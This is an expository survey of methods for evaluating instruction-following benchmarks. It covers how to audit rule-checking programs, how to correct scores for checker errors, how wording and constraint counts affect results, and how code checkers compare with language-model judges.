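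Benchmark builders often keep a *reference response*, one known to pass, as evidence that a task can be done. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread constraints from IFBench over the turns of a conversation. They kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. Further filtering and rebalancing left 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program checks. When they later updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code, three of the reference responses failed.

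Xu and colleagues kept the three tasks and count them as failures for every model. This lowers a model's score by at most 0.24 percentage points and can't favour one model over another. It is unclear whether the old checkers passed three bad responses or the new ones fail three good ones. Reading the three responses would show which, and the researchers could then repair the checker or find a new reference.

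A reference response shows that a checker accepts at least one response, but not that it accepts the right ones. The eight-attempt filter removes tasks whose checkers wrongly reject nearly every good response, because no attempt passes, but it is more likely to keep tasks whose checkers accept bad ones.

A reference response is most useful when models almost never pass. The hardest constraint in the same benchmark requires 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, which could have meant that the checker was broken. But Gemini 3.1 Pro passed four of its 31 attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed twice, so the checker can accept a response.

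Xu and colleagues also left out four of IFBench's 58 constraint types. One of them requires nested bullet points, but its checker fails any response with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single bolded phrase causes a failure.

Other groups have changed IFBench's checks too. *Fixing ifbench* (Kipok, 2025) documents a change to NeMo-Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation software, that corrected how the checks handle emoji, punctuation, empty sentences and line breaks at the end of a response. Dong and colleagues repaired a number of faulty prompts and checkers in IFEval. Two scores under the same benchmark name can therefore come from different rules. Liquid AI avoids this ambiguity in its IFBench runs by tying them to an exact revision of the source and recording a content hash, a short code that changes if the content does.

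### How to audit a checker

The first step is to write short responses on both sides of each boundary and decide the right verdict by hand. For a limit of 100 words, that means at least one text of 100 words and one of 101, first in plain words and then with hyphens, contractions and headings. Suppose the rule is "include exactly two code blocks, each with at least one line of code":

| Test response | Right verdict | Fault it can reveal |
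|---|---|---|
| two blocks with code | pass | the checker rejects ordinary answers |
| one block, or three | fail | the checker tests only a minimum or a maximum |
| two blocks, one of them empty | fail | the checker counts markers and ignores the content |
| two blocks, with several blank lines in a row | pass | the checker mishandles empty lines |
| one block, and a sentence that quotes the markers | fail | the checker mistakes a quotation for a block |

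In a published copy of IFBench's code, one checker removes empty lines from a list while looping over it. This can make it skip the next line, so it may leave the second of two consecutive blank lines in place. Several blank lines in a row therefore make a better test than one, which would not reveal the fault.

A second implementation of the checker helps most if its programmer has seen the prompt but not the original code, because two programs that share a definition will agree even where the definition is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes the same problem with reference solutions, which can pass because they rest on the same assumptions as the check, even if nobody could pass by following the instructions. The researchers therefore also solved each case as instructed and measured the result. The equivalent for text is to have a person write a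 response from the prompt alone and run the checker on it.

That step could have revealed the most common fault found in the audit of *CAPITU*. Five of the eight false failures came from a constraint to use a bullet list. The program required a randomly chosen minimum number of items, but the prompt didn't include that minimum. The code worked as written, so ordinary tests would have passed. In two of the other false failures, the program wrongly counted "nos" in phrases like "nos momentos" (in the moments) as a first-person pronoun. In the last, it failed to recognize a valid connective.

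People should then review real responses, both passes and failures, without seeing the checker's verdicts. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark with up to 20 instructions per prompt, did this for 19 of its checkers. One had counted the opening line of a code block as a short title, so the researchers fixed it and rescored the saved responses. After that, 18 of the 19 checkers matched the human labels in every case. The other, which checked that a response named at least two sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses.

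Perfect agreement on a small sample is weak evidence that a checker is accurate. The researchers had between 15 and 31 labels per checker. If a checker were wrong 18% of the time, a random sample of 15 labels would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The chance is about the same with a 9% error rate and 31 labels, or a 3% error rate and 100 labels. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* says that a full audit with 100 labels per instruction has not been done yet.

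To estimate how often the checker is wrong, an auditor needs a random sample of passes and another of failures, ideally for each constraint type and each model. If some groups are sampled more heavily than others, the auditor has to weight each group by its actual share of the results. Near misses and surprising results are good places to look for faults, but they can't show how common the faults are.

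The reviewer is worth testing too. Dong and colleagues had a language model read the checkers' code and look for mismatches with the prompts. To see how many it missed, they had another model put deliberate errors into 900 test cases, and the reviewer caught 898. Deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, but without them there is no way to count what a reviewer misses.

Finally, the builder should save every response in its original form, number each version of the checkers, and publish the version number with the scores. After any change to the checkers, the builder can rerun them on the test cases, the reference responses and the saved responses, then list the verdicts that changed to see whether the repair affected only what it was meant to.

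### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

An audit can also be used to correct a published score. Let $p$ be the share of responses that truly satisfy a constraint, and $q$ the share that the checker passes. Let $a$ be the false-failure rate among responses that satisfy the constraint, and $b$ the false-pass rate among those that violate it. The checker's passes include most of the satisfying responses and a few of the violating ones:

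$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b = b + p(1-a-b)$$

If $a + b$ is less than 1, solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

Gupta and Joshi apply the same error model to training rewards, where a checker's errors weaken the learning signal by a factor of $1-a-b$.

Suppose a checker passes 780 of 1,000 responses, and an audit has found that $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 2%. Then the true score is $p = (0.78 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.05 - 0.02) = 0.76/0.93$, or 81.7%, which is 3.7 points higher than the reported 78%.

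| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response satisfies the constraint | 776 | 41 | 817 |
| Response violates the constraint | 4 | 179 | 183 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The false-failure rate $a$ is 41 out of 817, or 5%. The share of reported failures that are wrong is 41 out of 220, or 19%. Audits that start from reported failures measure the 19%, which is easy to mistake for $a$. Using it in the formula would give a corrected score of 96% instead of 82%.

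The audit of *CAPITU* shows how far apart these figures can be. Eight of the 47 reported failures were wrong, which is 17%. The paper also gives a false-negative rate of 8%, which is eight out of all 100 sampled cases. Neither figure is $a$, which within the sample would be eight out of the 61 responses that satisfied the constraint, or 13%. That is higher than it would be in a typical full run, because the researchers deliberately sampled almost as many failures as passes. If 90% of verdicts in a full run were passes and 17% of the failures were wrong, the wrong failures would make up 1.7% of all verdicts, and $a$ would be about 1.9%. This fits the paper's estimate that repairs would raise most models' scores by one or two points.

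The audit's 53 passes can't rule out that 5.5% of the passes in the full run were also wrong. Correcting those would lower the score by five points, while correcting the wrong failures would raise it by 1.7. The true score could therefore be anywhere from about 87% to 92%, so the reported 90% isn't a safe lower bound.

In the early version of Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the relationship is reversed. Vasileva disputed only 10.2% of the failures, but about two thirds of the 82,628 verdicts were failures. If every dispute was justified and there were no false passes, $a$ was about 18%. The paper also gives a second count of failures, 59,897, which would make $a$ 20%. Counting the disputed failures as passes would raise the overall pass rate by about seven points.

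An auditor who has sampled passes and failures from the run in question can skip $a$ and $b$ altogether. If $u$ is the share of reported failures that are wrong and $v$ is the share of passes that are wrong, then

$$p = q(1-v) + (1-q)u$$

The rates $a$ and $b$ are better suited than $u$ and $v$ to applying an old audit to new responses, such as those of a newly released model, because $u$ and $v$ change whenever a model gets better or worse at the constraint. With the same $a$ and $b$, if a model truly satisfied the constraint 95% of the time, 49% of its reported failures would be wrong instead of 19%.

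But $a$ and $b$ also vary between models, because habits such as adding notes or using bold type affect the checker's results. Suppose two models both score 78%, with $b$ at 2% for both, but $a$ is 5% for one and 10% for the other. Their true scores are 82% and 86%. Using an average $a$ for both would hide that difference. A corrected score above 100% shows that an old audit doesn't fit a new model. For example, if a model scores 97% and the formula uses 5% for $a$ and 2% for $b$, the corrected score is 102%.

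## How wording and the number of constraints change the score

A benchmark score corrected for checker errors still depends on how the builder words each constraint and how many constraints they put in a prompt. Either choice can change the score by more than most checker errors do.

### One constraint in several wordings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, varied only the sentence that states a required length, keeping the request, the length and the checker fixed. Their test, WISE, has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Up to thirteen models answered each version three times, and the checker split the entire response at spaces and counted the pieces.

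| Wording | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The percentages are averages over eleven models. The researchers left out two Gemini models whose saved responses were only about three words long, whatever the required length. They could not rule out that their own software had lost part of the output.

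The last wording in the table means the same as "Answer using exactly N words", but models complied about 20 points less often. Negation alone doesn't explain the gap, because "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain version. To test the effect of length and word order, the researchers gave nine of the models two longer affirmative sentences. The nine models scored 54.9% with the plain wording and 48.2% with "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words". With "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number last, they scored 36.7%, only 2.9 points more than with the "avoid" wording, which also ends with the number.

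The late-number sentence is also long, so the 11.5-point gap between the two longer sentences is a better estimate of how much putting the number late lowers the score. In both comparisons, the wordings with the unbroken phrase "exactly N words" scored highest. Models may have seen that phrase more often in training, though the researchers didn't test this. The late-number result matters more in practice than the "avoid" result, since people do write sentences like that one.

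The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 54.7% with the plain wording to 4.7% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. But Opus's score fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when an affirmative sentence put the number last.

The scores might differ partly because the wordings don't mean quite the same thing. Five people judged whether each of six wordings required exactly N words, at all four lengths. All five said yes every time for the plain wording and for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models complied 49.2% of the time with the first and 36.9% with the second. For "Avoid using any number of words other than N", 18 of 20 judgements were yes. The group was small, and it didn't judge the "do not" and "never" wordings or the two longer affirmative sentences.

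Wording also affects other kinds of constraint, though not always in the same direction:

| Constraint (six models) | Plain | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| reply only with JSON that has the required keys | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

In the keyword test, most failures under "avoid" were responses that never used the word, as if the instruction had banned it. The rise for JSON comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%. Most JSON failures were replies that the program could not parse, including correct objects inside a Markdown code block, so part of this effect comes from how the JSON was wrapped.

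These results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer, because Zhan and colleagues capped responses at 120 tokens and set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to none. A model that can draft and count before answering might be less sensitive to the phrasing.

### When a new wording changes the ranking

In WISE, new wordings often changed the ranking of models because some models' scores fell more than others. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. Among pairs of models whose scores differed under both the original wording and this one, 24.1% swapped order. That was the largest share for any of the five "avoid" and "exclude" wordings, and the smallest was 7.4%.

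Some pairs of models would swap order even if the wording stayed the same. The researchers ran the plain instruction twice, and in their published scores 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order between the two runs. A rerun alone could therefore produce the 7.4%, but the 24.1% is well above that level. In either case, a lead of one or two points is unreliable.

### Ten versions of every IFEval prompt

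In December 2025, Dong and colleagues used IFEval to study the problem. In a pilot, they took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, giving 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's results fluctuated from one step to the next. Many prompts changed from pass to fail between "at most 600" and "at most 610", although any response that meets the first limit also meets the second.

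IFEval++ keeps each of IFEval's 541 prompts and adds nine variants of each. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add another constraint that the checker ignores, and three change a setting or the task, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A language model wrote the variants, and the researchers used their model reviewer to filter out mistakes. The main score, *reliable@10*, is the share of groups (an original prompt and its nine variants) in which a model passes all ten prompts under strict scoring.

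| Model | IFEval | All ten versions | Ten independent passes at the IFEval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but its score fell by 18.3% of its original value. Qwen3-0.6B's score fell the most, by 61.8%. The ranking changed here too, with Gemma-3-27B moving from 17th to 7th among the 26 open models.

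These drops can overstate the effect of wording, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one even if the wording has no effect. The last column shows the expected score if a model passed each version independently at its IFEval rate. All four models score higher than this, so their failures are concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Isolating the effect of the variants would also require running the original prompt ten times with random sampling and counting how often all ten responses pass. Dong and colleagues used the model's most likely output each time, so repeating an identical prompt would give little new information.

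Only three of the nine variants are pure rewordings. GPT-5 passed all four prompts, the original and those three, in 90.4% of groups, compared with 86.5% with the extra constraint and 88.7% with the changed settings.

Faulty prompts also matter more under this score, because one impossible prompt fails the whole group. If 1% of the new prompts were faulty, about 9% of the groups would contain at least one. The filter caught 99.9% of planted errors in a test of 3,000, so the real figure is probably lower. GPT-5's result also shows that at least 78.4% of the groups can be passed.

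### Adding constraints

IFEval stops at three constraints per prompt, while Constraint Saturation Evaluation goes up to 12. Averaged over Vasileva's 15 models, the constraint-level score for prompts with $k$ constraints closely follows

$$s(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint lowers the pass rate by about 8% of its current value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the scores for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points.

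| Constraints in the prompt | Formula | Constraint-level score | Prompt-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

The prompt-level score falls as constraints are added because a longer list gives the model more chances to fail and because each constraint becomes harder to meet alongside others. For example, models nearly always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54% of the time across prompts with any number of constraints. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell much less, from 98% alone to 90% overall. Scores fell about twice as fast for constraints on the structure of the text as for constraints on its words and letters.

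The formula describes the models as a group rather than any single model. GPT-5.5 scored 98.4% with one constraint, 80.2% with eight and 53.0% with 12, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen to 12.1% with eight, partly because of missing tags and the output limit. GPT-5.5's prompt-level score fell below 50% at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below that level at three or fewer.

Vasileva compares the limit of five or six constraints to human working memory, but the number depends heavily on what the constraints are. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about half as many rules when the text was full of words to replace. The paper's review of earlier work also describes IFScale, a benchmark in which the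 best model included 68% of 500 required words.

It is less clear how much of the decline comes from constraints conflicting with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) measures how hard it is to follow each pair of instructions together and suggests that conflicts explain part of the decline. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to 20 constraints. They found that some pairs of constraints help or hinder each other, and that the effect of a constraint's position in the list differs between models. Vasileva, however, shuffled the order and found that position had almost no effect.

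The prompts may explain some of this disagreement. Purpura and colleagues drew from a pool of 21 constraints, so their longest prompts contain nearly all of them, usually including both "two or three paragraphs" and "lists using only dashes". Vasileva rejected incompatible sets before testing. The measures also differ. Purpura and colleagues record how often a response satisfies both constraints in a pair. This figure will be low for any two hard constraints, even if neither affects the other.

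### How independent the failures are

Vasileva concludes that failures are "nearly independent" and that the prompt-level score is therefore close to the product of the individual pass rates. The published averages don't multiply that way. Eight independent constraints with a pass rate of 40.7% would all pass only

$$0.407^8 \approx 0.08\%$$

of the time, but the actual figure is 5.7%, more than 70 times higher.

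Averaging over models explains part of this. Suppose one model passes 80% of constraints and another passes none. Their average is 40%, which would predict that $0.4^8$, or 0.07%, of prompts have all eight constraints satisfied. But the first model would satisfy all eight in 17% of prompts, so the average prompt-level score is about 8%. Taking the eighth power of each model's pass rate at eight constraints, then averaging the 15 results, gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

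Differences between constraints can have a similar effect, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose one prompt has two constraints that each pass 90% of the time, and another has two that each pass 10% of the time. Constraints pass half the time on average, but the average prompt-level score is 41%, above the 25% given by $0.5^2$. If each prompt had one constraint of each kind, the score would be 9%. Vasileva's filter keeps certain types of constraint apart, so it may also group the rest, but it is hard to say by how much.

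A comparison within one model avoids the first problem. With six constraints per prompt, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them. Its prompt-level score would be 40% if failures were independent, but it was at least 50%, since it didn't drop below that level until seven constraints. With five per prompt, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints. Its prompt-level score would be 33% if failures were independent, but it was also at least 50%. Successes and failures therefore cluster by prompt, even for a single model.

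This is compatible with the low average correlation between failures noted earlier (0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always failing together), because eight constraints form 28 pairs and small correlations add up. If a model meets 80% of constraints and its failures are independent, it will meet all eight 17% of the time. If every pair has a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model clustered successes, gives about 24%. The correlations are also rough estimates, because any given pair appears together in only about 1% of prompts with four constraints.

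Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the product rule more directly with up to ten IFEval-style constraints. They predicted each model's score by multiplying its pass rates for the constraints in a prompt. For ten constraints, the predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when the rates were measured one constraint at a time, but by only two when the rates came from prompts that also had ten constraints. The two-point error is less impressive for the weaker models, whose low scores at ten constraints leave little room for error. Still, the product rule seems to be a fair approximation for one model when its pass rates come from prompts of the same size. It fails when applied to an average over many models.

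Some pairs of constraints are far from independent. If a prompt requires exactly five sentences whose first letters spell "DREAM", a model that writes four sentences breaks both constraints with one mistake. In Vasileva's data, the correlation between an exact sentence count and this kind of acrostic is 0.50. The correlation is 0.49 for two constraints on the numbers in a text, and 0.52 for a required table and a required bullet list.

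### How checker errors multiply

A checker's mistakes compound across constraints, as a model's do. Suppose a model satisfies every constraint, but the checker wrongly fails each one at rate $a$. If the errors are independent, the prompt-level score for $k$ constraints is $(1-a)^k$.

| Constraints in the prompt | 1% false failures | 2% false failures | 5% false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
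| 3 | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 8 | 92% | 85% | 66% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% | 54% |

If the checker wrongly fails 2% of the constraints a model has met, an error rate that would go unnoticed in most small audits, a model that follows every constraint perfectly loses 6 points with three constraints and 15 with eight. A second perfect model whose writing habits raised this rate to 4% would score 72% with eight constraints and seem 13 points worse than the first.

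False passes distort the score less here, because a bad response passes only if the checker passes every constraint. Suppose a model fully satisfies 200 of 1,000 prompts with eight constraints each and breaks exactly one constraint in another 250. If the checker wrongly fails 2% of satisfied constraints and wrongly passes 2% of broken ones, it will fail about 30 of the 200 good responses and pass about four of the 250 bad ones. Responses with more violations almost never pass. As the number of constraints grows, prompt-level scores therefore tend to understate how often a model satisfies all of them.

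All this assumes that the constraints' checkers err independently. They don't when they share code, such as the function that finds the answer or splits it into sentences. If all eight constraints depend on one sentence splitter, and its mistakes fail all eight in 2% of responses, the perfect model scores 98% instead of 85%. If four depend on the splitter and the other four have separate code with the same error rate, there are five independent sources of error, so the score is $0.98^5$, or 90%. The constraint-level score is 98% in all three cases, so they can't be distinguished by auditing one constraint at a time.

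Real checkers fall somewhere in between. If the sentence splitter counts one sentence too many, a response can fail a constraint that asks for an exact number of sentences but still pass one that asks for at least four, so a shared mistake needn't affect every constraint that uses the splitter. An error in finding the answer affects many more constraints, as when Vasileva's program scored the reasoning of responses without tags.

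An auditor can measure the combined effect by checking whole responses instead of single verdicts. It is best to start with responses that failed exactly one constraint, because a single false failure changes the prompt's result. Responses that failed several constraints that use the same function are worth checking separately.

### What to publish with a score

A report should give both the constraint-level and prompt-level scores, and break both down by the number of constraints if that number varies. Otherwise, a new version of a benchmark could seem harder only because its prompts contain more constraints.

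A benchmark builder should test several natural wordings of each constraint and publish all of them. Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the wordings, the score on the worst one, and the gap between best and worst. For their six original exact-count wordings, the average was 42.5%, the worst score was 28.9%, and the gap was 21.2 points. The worst score means little without the list of wordings. Claude Opus 4.8's score varied by only 4 points across those six wordings but by 57 across the set that included "Use no word count except N". Adding wordings can lower the worst score but never raise it, so the builder should fix the list before looking at any results.

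IFEval++ measures how often a model succeeds on the same task in every wording, which none of those figures shows. For example, a model that passes half the tasks in one wording and only the other half in a second wording has an average and a worst score of 50%, but it passes no task in both wordings.

Sampling each prompt repeatedly shows how much the score varies between runs, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts per prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any attempt succeeded, their prompt-level scores rose by at most 22 to 24 points. Independent attempts would have raised the scores by more than 50 points, so the models were mostly failing the same prompts each time.

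The confidence interval around a score has to account for correlation between responses to the same task. Suppose a model passes 50% of 300 responses, three for each of 100 tasks. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would be about 6 points either side. If the three responses to a task always had the same result, the sample would effectively be 100 observations, and the interval would be about 10 points either side. Kutomanov cites a 2024 analysis in which standard errors that allowed for related questions were up to three times the naive ones. The usual remedy is to group all responses to a task, including responses to different wordings of it, when computing the interval.

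The width of an interval depends partly on which models the result is meant to cover. For the 20-point gap between "Answer using exactly N words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Zhan and colleagues calculated an interval of 18 to 23 points for the eleven models they tested. The interval widened to 13 to 29 points when they treated those models and their developers as a sample of a wider population.

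The number of prompts needed also depends on the purpose. Harada and colleagues found that 50 tasks at each number of constraints, 500 prompts in all, were enough for a stable estimate of how performance declines. But with only 50 prompts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide to distinguish most competing models at any one number of constraints.

Finally, the report should name the exact version of the prompts and the checker, say whether scoring was strict or loose, and give the output limit and sampling settings. It should also publish the checker's measured false-failure and false-pass rates, ideally for whole prompts. With eight constraints per prompt, fixing the checker so that its false-failure rate per constraint drops from 2% to 1% raises a perfect model's score from 85% to 92%. Without a version number, readers could mistake that gain for an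 improvement in the model.

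## Choosing between a program and a model judge

A program can check only the rules that someone can write as code. It can count the words in a condolence letter, but it can't tell whether the letter is kind, on topic, or accurate. Benchmarks that include such requirements use a model judge. Some also use the judge to check word counts and formats, which saves writing a checker for each constraint.

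### Grades, comparisons and lists

A judge can give a response one overall grade, but the grade is hard to interpret because a builder who wants a pass-or-fail verdict has to decide whether 7 out of 10 is a pass. The same problem arises when each grade covers a single constraint, as in the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, where GPT-4o mini scores compliance with each semantic or legal rule from 0 to 10.

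A judge can also compare two responses and pick the one that follows the instruction better. This suits training methods that need only a ranking, but the better response may still break a rule. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tried to reuse an older set of such comparisons and found it unreliable because some preferred responses violated constraints and some rejected ones satisfied them all.

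Many benchmarks instead give the judge a list of yes-or-no questions. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the prompt asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e. The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The questions are whether the response has exactly two sentences, whether it avoids the letter e, and whether its grammar and wording are correct. Human annotators answered yes, no and yes. Benchmarks can compute constraint-level and prompt-level scores from such answers just as they do from a program's verdicts. A program could have checked the number of sentences and the letter e, but not the grammar and wording.

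Judges are also more accurate when they are given a list of constraints to check. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges rank several responses to each of 842 instructions, and compared the rankings with human ones using Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GLM-4.6, a large open model, reached 0.42 when it checked a list and 0.27 when it compared responses in pairs. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.57 with a list and 0.51 with pairs. Part of the advantage comes from human work, since people had corrected the lists and the judge no longer had to find the constraints in a long prompt.

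The list design goes back to three benchmarks from 2024: FollowBench (Jiang et al.), InFoBench (Qin et al.), and ComplexBench (Wen et al.).

| Benchmark | How it builds a test | What it leaves to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | adds constraints to the same instruction, one level at a time | whether the response meets the constraints added so far |
| InFoBench | splits an instruction into simple requirements | a yes or no for each requirement; the score is the share met |
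| ComplexBench | combines constraints into structures such as chains and selections | each requirement, including those that matter only if an earlier step went a certain way |

FollowBench can show at what point a model starts to fail, and InFoBench can show which requirement it missed. ComplexBench is closest to real instructions such as "if the review is negative, apologise first", but it makes the judge's task harder. Wen and colleagues later found that judges were less accurate on chains and selections than on plain lists.

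### Judges and code on the same constraints

Su and colleagues built VIFBENCH to test whether a judge can recognise a violation. It contains 820 English writing prompts, each with a response and a label. Every prompt has at least one formal constraint, such as a word count or a required keyword, and at least one constraint on meaning. The constraints on meaning cover only topic and tone, which the researchers considered the least subjective.

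The researchers had a model write a response to each prompt, then checked the response and regenerated it until it met every constraint. To create violations, they changed the prompt so that the response no longer satisfied it. For example, a 90-word response written for a 100-word limit breaks the rule if the limit becomes 80. The set has 391 responses that follow their prompt and 429 that don't. Many of the violations are hard to spot because the text is still fluent and on topic.

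The table shows five ways of using GPT-4.1 to judge the same responses.

| Method | False passes (of 429) | False failures (of 391) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| one question about the whole prompt, with two worked examples | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| a step-by-step prompt, tuned automatically | 41 | 173 | 74% |
| a debate between three roles played by the model | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| a separate question for each constraint, combined by a logic solver | 81 | 49 | 84% |
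| code for formal constraints, the model for meaning, combined by a solver | 23 | 18 | 95% |

The plain judge passed 81% of the responses that broke a rule. Its F1 score, the main score in the paper, looks better at 69%. F1 combines the share of passes that are correct with the share of good responses that pass. But a judge that passed everything would score 65% on this test, and GPT-4o scored only 66%. Tuning the prompt removed most of the false passes but added 171 false failures, so much of the change came from the judge becoming stricter.

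The bottom two rows give the clearest comparison of code with a model judge, because both methods split the prompt into constraints and use a solver. Writing code for the formal constraints cut the number of errors from 130 to 41. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. GPT-4.1 was much better at judging meaning. Only 12 of the full system's 41 errors came from a wrong verdict on topic or tone, although every prompt had at least one such constraint. Constraints on humour or tact would probably have caused more errors.

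The full system, NSVIF, works in four steps:

1. A model lists the constraints in the prompt and writes a logical formula for how they combine, using "and", "or", "not" and "if".
2. The model labels each constraint as formal or semantic.
3. For a formal constraint, it writes a short Python program and runs it on the response. For a semantic one, it answers a question about the response. If a program still crashes after three repairs, the model judges that constraint directly.
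4. Z3, a logic solver, puts the results into the formula and returns a pass or a fail.

Su and colleagues credit the solver with part of the improvement from 78% to 84%, but its contribution is uncertain because the formula is easy to evaluate once every constraint is marked true or false. The improvement may come mostly from asking about one constraint at a time.

In 24 of the 41 remaining errors, GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checking program, so the program correctly judged the altered text instead of the original. Having software pass the saved response directly to the program would prevent this and could raise the share of correct verdicts to about 98%.

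Code also agreed with human verdicts more often than a model judge did in *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate desktop software. Using the same checklist, code agreed with people on 113 of 120 completed tasks and the judge on 95. However, the code could read the exact state of the application, while the judge worked from the agent's record and screenshots. With text constraints, both see the same response, so these figures probably overstate the difference for text.

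Wen and colleagues found that judges do better on numerical and format constraints than on style or social situation. Judges can still be bad at counting, because this finding compares kinds of constraint, not a judge with a program. The size of the count probably matters too, since three listed options are easier to count than 487 words. Uncertain labels don't fully explain why style was difficult, because human annotators outperformed the judges by the widest margin on style and social situation.

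### Errors in reading the rule

Some errors come from interpreting the prompt rather than from counting. One prompt in *MCJudgeBench* asks for the age rating of a violent video game and an explanation of at most 50 characters. It also includes an instruction to output "R-rated" if the content is R-rated, and the response is just "R-rated". Human annotators decided that the response broke the 50-character limit because it gave no explanation. A program that measured the explanation would find zero characters and pass it. The prompt could also mean that an R-rated game needs no explanation. A model judge has to choose an interpretation each time, whereas a program applies the one its author chose.

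Model judges tend to be lenient when a response only partly satisfies a constraint. Lee and colleagues had people label 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, then tested seven models as judges, some with and without reasoning. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label 85.8% of the time. People had labelled 85.0% of the constraints as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would have been right 85.0% of the time, and 8 of the 11 set-ups did worse than that. Most of the judges found some violations, but they also failed constraints that the response had met. They marked partly satisfied constraints as satisfied more often than they labelled them correctly.

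In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They took 500 constraints from real conversations and, for each one, had strong models write one response that followed it and one that broke it. Four judges correctly failed more than 98% of the responses written to break a constraint but passed only 85% to 91% of those written to follow one.

The difference probably comes from how the tests were made. A model told to break a rule usually does so blatantly, while a violation in VIFBENCH can be a few words over a limit. The judges may also have been right to reject some responses that were written to follow a rule but broke it, since the researchers checked only some responses by hand. The researchers had also removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, and three of the four judges tested had been used for that filtering. The judges' overall accuracy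 of 92% to 95% therefore applies to clear constraints and obvious violations.

Asking a model judge more explicit questions reduces misreadings. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle phone calls, had a judge assess 88 calls that code could also score. The judge agreed with the code on 76 calls when given a prose description of the desired outcome, and on 85 when given explicit checks and the matching evidence. But the code sometimes misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a term. The judges also made mistakes, overlooking a clause in one case and contradicting the evidence they had quoted in another. Agreement between a judge and a program therefore can't replace human labels.

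### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge may also give different answers to the same question. Lee and colleagues asked each judge about the same responses five times, with random sampling on. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 were 9.5% and 14.7%, respectively. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, changed its verdict on 35.4%.

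A model judge's verdicts can change with how the question is presented, even when random sampling is off. The researchers turned sampling off and then reordered the constraints, changed the list's formatting or moved sections of the judging prompt. Between 3% and 11% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Where the change affected accuracy, it made the verdict better about as often as worse, so these changes add noise to a score without pushing it far in either direction. Verdicts on whether a response stuck to its source material were among the least stable.

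A judge's consistency across repeated runs is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a judge, like a program, can make the same mistake every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at telling the three labels apart.

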